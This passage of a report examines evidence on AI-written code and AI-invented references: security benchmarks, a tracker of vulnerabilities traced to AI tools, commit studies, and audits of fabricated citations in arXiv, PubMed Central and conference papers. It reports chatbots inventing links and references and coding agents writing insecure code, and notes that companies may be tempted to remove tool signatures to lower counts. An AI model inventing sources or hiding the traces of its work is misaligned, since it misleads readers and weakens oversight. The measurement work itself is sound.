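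The gap between working code and secure code is much larger on harder tasks. The technology news site SecurityBrief reported on a study by Ilya Kabanov, which the security company Checkmarx funded but says it did not design. The newest models he compared solved 83 to 95% of 200 coding tasks, up from 44 to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24 to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to expose. This means at least 47% of their answers worked but were insecure, compared with 13 to 28% for the newest flagship models tested in Bochum. The size of the gap depends heavily on who chose the tasks, so the change between versions on a fixed set of tasks is more informative.

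### Invented links and faulty references

A reference is easier to check than a program, because a page or paper either exists or it doesn't. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links that ten systems gave in answer to 100 research questions. Eight were chatbots with web search, and two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. The researchers counted a link as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of it.

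The links per question in the table come from dividing each system's total by 100, and the last column multiplies the other two.

| System | Links per question | Share invented | Invented links per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 4.8% | 0.8 |
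| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o with search | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 15.0 |

The two Claude versions offer the clearest comparison between successive models. The share of invented links hardly changed, but the newer version gave nearly three times as many links, so its readers encountered about three times as many invented ones. As with insecure code, the number of errors can grow even when the error rate is stable.

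Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for chatbots with search. The agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than any OpenAI chatbot tested. Google's agent also had one of the best report-quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions, so a company choosing versions by that score would not have noticed its 15 invented links per report.

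The researchers call their rates conservative because they left out links to sites that block automated visitors, and some of those links may be invented. But they would also count a real page as invented if it disappeared before the archive saved it, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

Web search seems to help a great deal, though none of these studies tested the same model with and without it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites earlier tests of models without search, which found that between 14% and 95% of references were invented or wrong. Those tests asked for academic references rather than links and defined errors in different ways, so the comparison with the 3 to 13% above is only a rough guide. Search also can't help if the model doesn't use the results. Whenever one of the four OpenAI chatbots gave a link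 that did not open, the archive had no record of it, which suggests that the model made up the address instead of copying it from a search result.

Newer models still make many mistakes when citing real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers, with search switched on, and asked for a complete reference. Of the references they produced, 50.9% were correct in every field. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, probably because the models relied on memory even when they could search. The mistakes may therefore mostly affect researchers whose work is new or little known, and whose citations are harder to trace.

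Automatic checking removes most of these errors. When the researchers had the models revise their entries against official records, the fully correct share rose to 78.3%. For web links, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch wrote an 83-line program that tests whether a link works, and let newer models use it to correct their own answers. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked visits, but most of those in a sample worked. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing the same bad links, and 7.5% of its final links were broken.

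A company could therefore count invented links in every new version before release, at very little cost. Readers of published papers and court filings encounter these errors, and other researchers have searched for them there.

### What the tests leave out

Each CWEval task requires only one function, but in a real project the model can also copy from surrounding code, which can make its output much more or less secure. In Python tasks that load external data, 80% of the working programs were insecure, mostly because they used an unsafe loader that the task file had already imported. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, none were insecure. People who maintain such components can protect third parties by making the defaults safe, whichever chatbot the programmer uses.

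No human reviewed the code before the attack test. A careful reviewer would catch some of the flaws, but the engineers whom Bappy and colleagues watched mostly did not. Automatic review does better. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested it with four Claude models on 26 Python tasks. First drafts by Claude Sonnet 5 had 1.44 scanner warnings on average, compared with 1.09 for the older Sonnet 4.6. A second model then reviewed each draft, and the first one rewrote it using the review and the scanner's warnings. This cut warnings by 57% across the four models, but 15 to 22% of repairs introduced at least one new kind of warning. Sonnet 4.6 still had fewer warnings than Sonnet 5 after the repairs. Surikov counted warnings, not successful attacks, and Sonnet 5 may have had more warnings simply because it wrote longer programs.

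Repeating a test also makes it less reliable. CWEval has been public since January 2025, before most of the models in the Bochum study came out, so their training data may include its tasks. Leaked tasks would make newer versions look safer than they are, but would not easily explain why some flaws returned. A tester could keep the tasks secret, but then outsiders could not check the result.

The studies mostly compare versions that companies sell to programmers under separate names. A company can also change the model behind a consumer chatbot without renaming it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. That update lasted only a few days, so an outside group could have tested it only if it was already running tests continuously.

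The average over 119 tasks treats every flaw as equally common and equally harmful. The effect on people who use the software depends on how often programmers ask for each kind of function and how many customers rely on it, and a benchmark does not measure either. If a new model version stops writing code that exposes website visitors to cross-site scripting but starts writing code that misreads memory, its score could stay the same while the public is better or worse off.

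Testers also find only the harms they thought to look for. CWEval covers 31 of the hundreds of weaknesses in the catalogue. Rao and colleagues counted citations to pages that do not exist, but not citations to real pages that fail to support the sentence citing them.

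## Tracing flaws in released software back to AI-written code

Public records can show some of the flaws that reach people who use software, which a benchmark can't do. Open-source projects publish their code and its history, and several databases list known vulnerabilities. Some researchers trace a listed vulnerability back to whoever wrote the faulty code. Others collect AI-written code and look for flaws in it.

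### From a published flaw to its author

Most open-source projects keep their code in Git, a program that tracks changes. Programmers save their work in batches called commits, which store the lines that changed, the date, a short message, and the author's name and email address. When somebody reports a vulnerability, the project usually fixes it in a new commit. A notice called an advisory then appears in a database, describing the flaw and often linking to the fix.

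*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that GitHub Copilot introduced into data-formulator, a Microsoft project. Copilot added a feature that pasted a table name from the user straight into a database query, so an attacker could have typed a database command in place of the name. The maintainer removed that code several weeks later. A researcher can trace such a flaw by using Git to find which earlier commit added the lines that the fix removed, then checking that commit for the mark of an AI tool, such as a line that lists the tool as co-author or a bot's email address.

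Tracing is harder when the fix only adds code. The Java programs that never checked a server's name, for example, contain no faulty line, so a researcher would have to guess the flaw's origin from the surrounding lines. Git also reports who last changed a line, and that person may only have reformatted it.

Georgia Tech's SSLab has applied the method on a large scale in its *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker started in May 2025. The researchers collect advisories from public databases, trace those with a known fix, and look for commits with the marks of about 40 AI tools. According to the tracker's method page, they then use a language model to check from the fix whether the marked commit introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

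### How many cases the tracker has confirmed

By 20 March 2026 the researchers had confirmed 74 cases among 43,849 advisories, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* (2026). Georgia Tech's April press release, *Bad Vibes*, rates 14 of them critical and 25 high, and dates about 18 to 2025. Infosecurity's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Adding the 2025 cases brings the total to 74, so the March count covers only about three weeks.

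The latest count, through 24 March, is 78 among 46,831 advisories. Panorama's *Vibe Coding* (2026), an Italian magazine article written after mid-July, gives the same total and end date, so the public count had apparently not changed for more than three months.

More programmers were using AI tools and people were finding more flaws of every kind, so the jump from 6 to 35 does not have to mean that the tools got worse. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database for 2026 up to 23 September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. AI tools that search for flaws are one cause of the increase. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports a count of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help in the first half of 2026. A single project can also affect the total, as about 20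 of the 74 cases come from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, calls 74 a lower bound. The researchers can recognise AI-written code only by the marks AI tools leave in it, which programmers often remove. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and Zhao says its developers rely heavily on AI, but they have removed most of the traces. Based on projects like this, his informed guess is that the true number across open-source software is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. The researchers also had a fix to work from for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, and they can't trace flaws in private code or flaws that nobody reports.

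The count can also be too high, because a language model makes the final judgement and the lab warns that it may misclassify borderline cases. A few of the 78 may be wrong, but the count probably leaves out far more cases because of missing marks.

Dividing 74 by 43,849 gives 0.17%, but that is not the rate at which AI-written code causes vulnerabilities. Zhao points out that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub at the time, so AI-written code would have to be implausibly safe to cause so few. Missing marks are only part of the reason the figure is so low. Many advisories concern code that people wrote before these tools existed, so AI's share of today's advisories would be well below its share of today's commits even if AI-written code were exactly as risky as human code. A real rate would divide the flaws in AI-written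 code by the amount of AI-written code from the same period.

Most published flaws also have no record of harming anyone. Of the 1,061 flaws that Joos reports, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. At that rate, attackers would have used about one of the 78.

### Security warnings in AI-marked commits

Liu and colleagues began with the AI-written code itself, so their count does not depend on anyone reporting a flaw. They searched GitHub for commits with an AI tool's mark in projects that at least 100 users had starred. They found marked commits in 6,699 repositories (the stores in which projects keep their code) with code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. After they kept only the five most common tools and dropped commits they could not analyse, 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories remained.

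For each commit, the researchers ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after the change. They counted a warning as new only if it concerned a line that the commit had changed.

| Type of warning | New warnings | Share of all | Commits with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style and maintainability | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Errors that can make the program fail | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
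| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

The headline total of 484,366 therefore consists mostly of untidy code, which takes up maintainers' time but rarely harms users. Of the security warnings, 38% concern file paths that an outsider might be able to manipulate. Another 1,212 concern search patterns that the program does not set in advance, the kind of code that the newest flagship models had started writing in laboratory tests. AI-marked commits added about 1.5 security warnings for every one they removed, but they removed slightly more style warnings than they added.

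A warning is weaker evidence than a traced vulnerability, because the risky pattern may be harmless in context. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 99 warnings by hand and found that about 86% were real problems. A sample of that size would contain only about five security warnings, too few to estimate reliably what share of security warnings are real.

The researchers also looked for each warning in the latest version of its repository and found that 22.7% were still there. That rate covers all three types of warning, so it mostly reflects style warnings. If security warnings survived equally often, about 5,000 would remain. Some of the warnings that disappeared may never have been noticed, because the researchers also counted a warning as gone if a programmer had deleted or rewritten the whole file. Warnings more than nine months old had survived about as often (22.8%) as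 those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that most clean-up happens early and that the remaining warnings tend to stay.

### Tools that sign their work

Claude Code wrote the faulty code in 27 of the 35 cases from March, and Copilot in four. Zhao told Infosecurity that Claude Code "always leaves a signature", while Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Claude Code was also growing very quickly at the time.

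Claude is also the AI tool credited most often in repairs. Segal and colleagues searched the commits that advisories cite, which are usually the fixes, and found that 448 advisories cited a commit crediting an AI tool. The table compares the March cases with these repairs and with the commits that Liu and colleagues studied. An advisory can credit more than one tool.

| Tool | Confirmed flaws, March 2026 | Advisories with a marked repair | Marked commits studied | Security warnings per 100 commits |
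|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27 | 306 | 138,249 | 10.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4 | 57 | 118,012 | 4.5 |
| Cursor | 1 | 42 | 19,587 | 9.0 |
| Devin | 2 | 3 | 14,302 | 4.3 |
| Gemini | 0 | 4 | 12,429 | 6.2 |

The last column is a fairer comparison than the first because it leaves unsigned work out of both the warnings and the commits. Claude still has the highest rate. Liu and colleagues caution that the differences may come from how people use the tools. A commit where an agent builds a whole feature has more places for a flaw than one that changes a few lines, and the table doesn't adjust for commit length.

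Publishing raw counts of flaws by tool also gives companies an incentive to remove the signatures their tools leave. Removing them lowers a company's count and makes flaws harder to trace, but doesn't make the software safer.

### AI-written code compared with human code

Unlike the Copilot experiments, neither the tracker nor the commit study includes a comparison with code written without AI, so neither shows that AI made software less safe. Liu and colleagues decided against one because programmers often use AI without leaving a mark, which means an unmarked commit may not be human work.

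Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, avoided this problem by using human code that predated the AI code. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and identified the function or file each comment described. They then matched each function or file with up to two pieces of code from the same repository, in the same language and of similar length, that dated from a stable period before the first sign of AI there.

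A security checker raised 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per 1,000 lines of human code. Unused variables and unreachable code, which are harmless, made up about 45% of the alerts for AI and 51% for humans. If those shares apply to the totals, these harmless alerts account for about 70% of the difference. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.514 per 1,000 lines for AI and 0.520 for humans. They were more common in AI-written code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less common in C++, Java and Python.

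The result applies mainly to people who asked a chatbot for a piece of code and said so in a comment, and they may be more careful than average. The sample ends in December 2025, so it probably contains little work in which an agent built most of a project. The human code came from mature projects whose maintainers had perhaps already cleaned it up, which would make the AI code look worse by comparison. Programmers also changed the AI-written code more often over the following 30 and 90 days, and were slightly more likely to fix it.

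As with the Gmail programs written with Copilot, the amount of code matters as well as its quality. At these densities, a project that produced 50% more code with AI would have about 48% more high-risk alerts.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 4,762 pull requests, proposals to merge changes into a project, that AI agents had made to popular Python projects and that nobody had commented on. In 98.53% of cases, the number of security warnings in the project stayed the same. Similarly, 98.3% of commits in Liu and colleagues' data added no security warning. Customers are exposed to the remainder, which is large in absolute terms. The Register reports that Claude Code had made more than 15 million commits on GitHub. If 1.7% of them added a security warning, that would be about 255,000 commits.

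OpenAI's agent Codex made 4,557 of the 4,762 pull requests, and maintainers accepted 95.7% of those without comment. Accepted and rejected requests had similar effects on security, so maintainers do not seem to have filtered out the risky ones. The study does not compare these requests with human-written ones. A request that removes one flaw and adds another can leave the total number of flaws unchanged, which hides the new flaw.

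Agents reduce harm when they repair vulnerabilities. Segal and colleagues found marks of AI use on commits cited by 1.0% of the advisories published in 2025 and 4.1% of those published in 2026. The monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9% from July to September. About half of these advisories were rated high or critical, a share similar to that of other advisories from the same months. For a few, the only mark was a settings file for an AI tool, added in the same commit.

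Subtracting the tracker's 78 flaws from these repairs would not measure the net benefit. Repairs are recent, so AI marks on them show up at once, while the flaws they remove may be many years old. Most of the flaws that AI tools are writing now will enter the databases later. Segal and colleagues also did not measure who wrote the original flaws or how well the repairs worked.

### What a commit record would need to reveal a worse version

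None of these studies could have detected a regression in a particular model. Liu and colleagues group all versions of a tool under one name, and the tracker identifies only the tool. There are also too few confirmed vulnerabilities, since a monthly count of 27 can easily rise or fall by about ten through chance alone. People may also report a flaw only after the company has replaced the version that wrote it.

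Security warnings appear immediately and in much larger numbers. If 1.7% of commits add one, comparing about 1,300 commits from each version would usually detect a doubling. Detecting a rise of one fifth would take about 25,000 from each. The real requirement would be higher because commits from the same project resemble one another, but Liu and colleagues had 138,249 commits from Claude alone. They could have made the comparison if they had recorded which version wrote each commit.

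A difference between versions would still need a careful explanation, because programmers may give a new model harder tasks and the surrounding code matters a great deal. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and changed only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. Every model did worse, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When asked to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

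A flaw that Git traces to an agent may have begun as a human mistake in a neighbouring file. A model used mostly in old, insecure projects would look worse than an identical model used in well-kept ones. The matching that Mao and colleagues used would help. Researchers could compare code from a model's old and new versions in the same repository, in the same language and of similar length, during the weeks when programmers were using both.

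For this, each commit would need to record:

- the exact model version, with a date or build number in case an update kept the old name
- whether the tool completed a few lines or wrote the change by itself
- which lines the tool wrote and which a person wrote or edited

The record would also need a fixed format. Segal and colleagues had to discard 29 advisories because their program had mistaken two human contributors named Devin for the AI agent Devin. Many projects combine several commits into one when they accept a contribution, which can delete the co-author line. The software that merges commits would therefore have to preserve the record. Projects can set such rules themselves, and the Linux kernel already has a formal policy on AI-assisted contributions.

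Nobody verifies the marks that AI coding tools leave on their commits, and a programmer can add or delete them freely. This matters less for comparing two versions of a tool than for counting all flaws in AI-written code, provided that programmers delete both versions' marks equally often. If an update changes how often the tool signs its commits, or which kinds of work it signs, the rate of warnings per signed commit can change even if the code is no better or worse.

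## Audits of published papers for references that do not exist

Authors have to publish their reference lists, whereas programmers can delete the mark that an AI tool leaves on a commit. A reference that a chatbot invented therefore stays in the paper under the author's name, and anyone can look it up. An auditor only has to check whether the cited work exists, as with invented web links. Databases of scholarly works are large and mostly free, and a computer can do most of the searching.

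A database search can fail to find a real work because it is a thesis, an old book or an article in a language that the database covers badly, or because the search program misread the title. Such failures happened long before chatbots. Some auditors therefore check each suspicious reference individually until they are satisfied that the work does not exist. Others measure how many more references are untraceable now than before chatbots came into wide use.

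### Estimating the excess in four archives

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the excess for 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. The first three hold preprints, which authors post without peer review. PubMed Central holds biomedical journal articles, and the researchers took a random 10% of those available for reuse.

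The researchers searched for each reference by its title and left out the 18% of references that gave none. A program first searched a combined index of two free databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing small differences in wording, and found 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and re-read titles that the program had extracted badly, which left 1.54% without a match. The researchers looked for these on Google Scholar and accepted a title if there was a record of the work or if at least three records mentioned it.

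The share of references that failed all three searches was small and fairly steady until ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that steady share as the ordinary error rate of their method and measured the rise above it with a regression:

U = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + noise

Here U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one, and γ(v) is a constant for each cited journal or other venue v. The term ε(t) is the rise in the unmatched share between November 2022 and month t, after allowing for changes in which venues people cite. Multiplying ε(t) by the number of references in that month gives the estimated number of fabricated ones.

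Suppose an archive receives 100,000 references a month, of which 200 had no match before ChatGPT and 500 have none now. The excess of 300, or 0.3% of all references, is the estimated number of fabricated ones. The method does not identify which 300 of the 500 are fabricated, so each has a 60% chance of being fabricated. It can be used to estimate how common fabrication is in an archive, but not to show that a particular paper contains a fabricated reference.

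To test the estimates, eight students searched the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives. For each archive, the share of these references that did not exist agreed with the model's estimate, within a margin of up to ten percentage points.

| Archive | Mainly covers | References examined | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
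|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedical journals | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 fabricated references for all of 2025. Their monthly estimates end in August, so they projected the rest of the year from an exponential curve fitted to the earlier months. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August count, apparently because the researchers scaled their 10% sample up to the whole collection. The total is therefore only approximate, though the rates behind it are well supported.

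### A few in each of many papers

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that fabricated references were concentrated in a small number of badly affected papers, as they would be if they came mainly from fraudsters who had a chatbot write entire papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. Badly affected papers were more common on SSRN, where the same shares rose by 7.4 and 2.0 points.

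The most likely explanation is that authors ask a chatbot for references, get a mixture of real and invented ones, and do not check them all. Across arXiv's subfields, those whose abstracts a detection program rated as more AI-written had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44). The same pattern held for individual papers. This supports the link with chatbots but does not prove that a chatbot invented any particular reference.

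Affected papers also tended to have less experienced authors. Their last authors, usually the senior ones, had published about 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on comparable papers in arXiv and bioRxiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Someone new to a field is less likely to notice that a plausible reference does not exist, and so less likely to give the chatbot a thumbs-down for it.

### What moderators and journals let through

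arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission is suitable for the site, and they do not systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently reacting to other faults that tend to come with invented references. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still reached the site.

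The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published journal versions and estimated that peer review had left 85.3% of the fabricated references in place. This estimate excludes preprints that journals rejected, so journals may stop more fabricated references by rejecting papers than by correcting them. Rates of fabricated references were markedly higher in the least influential tenth of biomedical journals and markedly lower in the most influential tenth, but in the journals between them the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

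### An audit that checked references one at a time

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other large audit, *Fabricated citations*, as a research letter in The Lancet in May 2026. They examined papers that PubMed Central had made openly available between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method. Their program used the identifier attached to each reference to retrieve a record, then compared that record with the reference. If the two did not match, it searched four databases for the claimed work. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

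The audit checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from January to mid-February 2026 it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, which fits the pattern Zhao and colleagues found. Review articles, which summarise a field, had a 57% higher rate than other papers.

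Topaz and colleagues found one fabricated reference in every 24,000. The first audit, by Zhao and colleagues, estimated a rate 65 times as high for PubMed Central, at 0.27%, or about one in 370.

Part of the difference arises because the figures cover different periods. The 0.27% figure is for August 2025, while the 4,046 cases come from more than three years, and fabrication was rare at the start. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), the rate Topaz and colleagues found had reached 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so this is 0.013% of references. Using that rate cuts the difference from a factor of 65 to about 21.

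The choice of references probably explains most of what is left. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to an article listed in the PubMed database, and so left out 23% of the total. An invented article has no such number, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if the chatbot supplied another article's number or a publisher's software attached one by mistake. Most invented references should therefore be among the 23%. If 0.27% of all references in late 2025 were fabricated, but only 0.013% of those with an identifier were, then about 1.1% of those without one would have to be fabricated. That rate is high but believable, given SSRN's 1.91%, and hand-checking a few thousand references without identifiers would show whether it is right.

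The audits also differ in how much proof they require. Topaz and colleagues discarded doubtful cases, and about 91% of those they reported were fabrications. They did not measure how many they missed, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The excess method keeps doubtful cases, but it would also count anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as databases taking longer to add new papers. The students' searches suggest that this error is modest, far below a factor of 21.

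The excess is therefore the better estimate of how common fabricated references are. Zhao and colleagues call it a probable lower bound because their matching rules were lenient, though strictly only a count of confirmed cases can be a lower bound. The Lancet audit is more useful to publishers that want to know which papers to correct, and it follows the rise into 2026. However, if newer chatbots attach identifiers to invented references more often than older ones did, its count would go up even if authors were publishing no more fabrications than before.

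### Conference papers checked by hand

Smaller audits have found fabricated references in a higher share of papers in computing, where authors use chatbots heavily. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three series of computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged references that named one of these conferences or arXiv but had no match in the databases it checked, and the researchers then searched for each one. They found at least one fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the latest conference, 3.7% of papers had one.

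The search by hand was essential, because only 295 of the 2,950 papers the program had flagged contained a fabricated reference. Newer checking tools also raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which had serious faults. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of these but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. A conference that rejected papers based only on such a tool would punish many honest authors.

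The method also changes the result for a single conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports 100 fabricated references in 53 of 4,841 papers from the 2025 machine learning conference NeurIPS, or about 1% of the papers, based on a scan by GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, audited NeurIPS together with a security conference. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), they found that roughly one paper in twenty had at least two likely fabrications, which is a higher share than in the GPTZero scan despite the stricter criterion.

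In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a conference next February, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked 464 suspicious references from computing education papers published since 2021. They confirmed that 30 were fabricated, in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference, the number of confirmed fabricated references rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

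Of the 30, 13 were complete inventions. The other 17 combined the title of a real paper with false authors, and in some cases a false year or venue. A search by title alone, like the one Zhao and colleagues ran, would count those 17 as real. Denny and colleagues deliberately searched for references with the wrong authors, so their sample probably overstates how common such references are, but the 17 are still a reason to think that the 146,932 leaves out some fabrications.

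### Readers, reviewers and miscredited scholars

Readers lose time when they look up a fabricated reference, and may believe a claim that has no evidence behind it if they don't. Topaz and colleagues checked 30 references in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, published in a cancer journal, and found that 18 did not exist. The fabricated references fit the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors, so a surgeon reading the paper would have had no reason to doubt them.

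Fabricated references are a particular problem for people who write evidence reviews, because they must find every study on a question and weigh the results. A careful reviewer will spend hours trying to obtain a study that does not exist, while a careless one will repeat the claim without checking. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, some of the fabricated references have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. No audit has yet measured whether any patient received worse treatment as a result. A hospital librarian who searches the literature for clinicians told Retraction Watch, a news site about withdrawn papers, that she had not expected to find invented references in reputable journals.

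Scholars also receive credit for work they did not do. Nature (2026) reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a reference resembling his own 2021 preprint, but it named Nature as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. Denny and colleagues found a reference with the correct title, conference and identifier of a real paper on AI code generation, but it listed three other prominent scholars as the authors. The researchers who wrote the paper lost a citation, and universities consider citations in hiring and promotion.

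Zhao and colleagues studied arXiv papers and found that invented references were 22.2% less likely than real ones to name authors whom the researchers could identify. When invented references did name identifiable authors, those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than the authors in comparable real references, and were more likely to have male names. The real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. That probably harms lesser-known researchers more than the invented references do, because a chatbot that recommends mostly famous work affects many more references than it invents. But the comparison cannot rule out that people who rely on chatbots would have cited the famous papers anyway.

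Future audits will also be harder. Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works solely because papers cited them, so an author who checks an invented reference there may find an entry for it. Once three papers have repeated an invented reference, the method of Zhao and colleagues classifies it as real.

Authors have faced few penalties so far. At the time of the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, so f, the share of the harm that comes back to the user, must have been close to zero for these authors. Some organisations have started to raise f. arXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and some computing education venues now reject such papers without review. The organisers of the computational linguistics conference ACL 2026 found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during their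 final checks. An author who has lost a paper this way will probably look up the next reference a chatbot suggests, and may rate the answer by whether the reference exists.

### The rise in mid-2024

Both large audits found that the steepest rise in nonexistent references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, although researchers had started using chatbots for writing in early 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the introduction of AI search and research assistants that collect references from the web.

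Topaz and colleagues point instead to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical journal typically takes to publish a paper. A paper submitted in the first weeks of ChatGPT would have come out by the middle of 2023, so the delay explains the timing only if researchers also waited until about late 2023 to rely on chatbots for references. The explanation also fits arXiv poorly, since arXiv posts papers without a journal's delay and its rise began at about the same time. Topaz and colleagues also suggest more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes, but neither would readily explain a simultaneous rise on arXiv and SSRN.

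Search tools are also a doubtful explanation for the rise. In the tests described earlier, chatbots with web search seemed to invent fewer references, and OpenAI released its deep research agent only in February 2025, too late to have started the rise. But search may have added to the number of invented references if authors who saw working links in an answer asked for more references and checked fewer of them.

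The share of references in the literature that are fabricated depends on three things:

ε = s · h · k

where s is the share of references that authors take from chatbots, h is the share of those that the chatbot invented, and k is the share of the inventions that authors fail to remove. Only h is a property of the chatbot. In laboratory tests it varied from 11.4% to 56.8% between ten models, as *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports. If authors removed none of the inventions, arXiv's 0.39% would mean that between 0.7% and 3.4% of its references came from chatbots. If they removed half, the range would be twice as high.

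An audit measures only the product, ε. If a new version halved h while twice as many authors used it for references, ε would not change. ε could double because the model got worse, more authors used it, or authors trusted it more. Zhao and colleagues note that fabricated references kept increasing while models with reasoning and search were improving, so growth in use probably outweighed any fall in h.

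These audits have far more data than the register of vulnerabilities traced to AI tools, which records a few dozen cases a month. arXiv alone has more than 3,000 excess references a month, and chance would normally change that number by only a few per cent. But a reference list does not show which chatbot an author used, or when. Authors write over many months and may use several products, and companies replace their models within that time, so a paper from August 2025 may contain references from three or four model versions. Even a sudden jump in the monthly rate could not be attributed to one company's update.

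Journals could narrow this by asking authors which tool and version supplied their references, and in which month. But an author who did not check whether a cited paper exists might not remember, and the threat of a ban gives authors a reason not to disclose the tool.

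## Court records, complaints and surveys of the people affected

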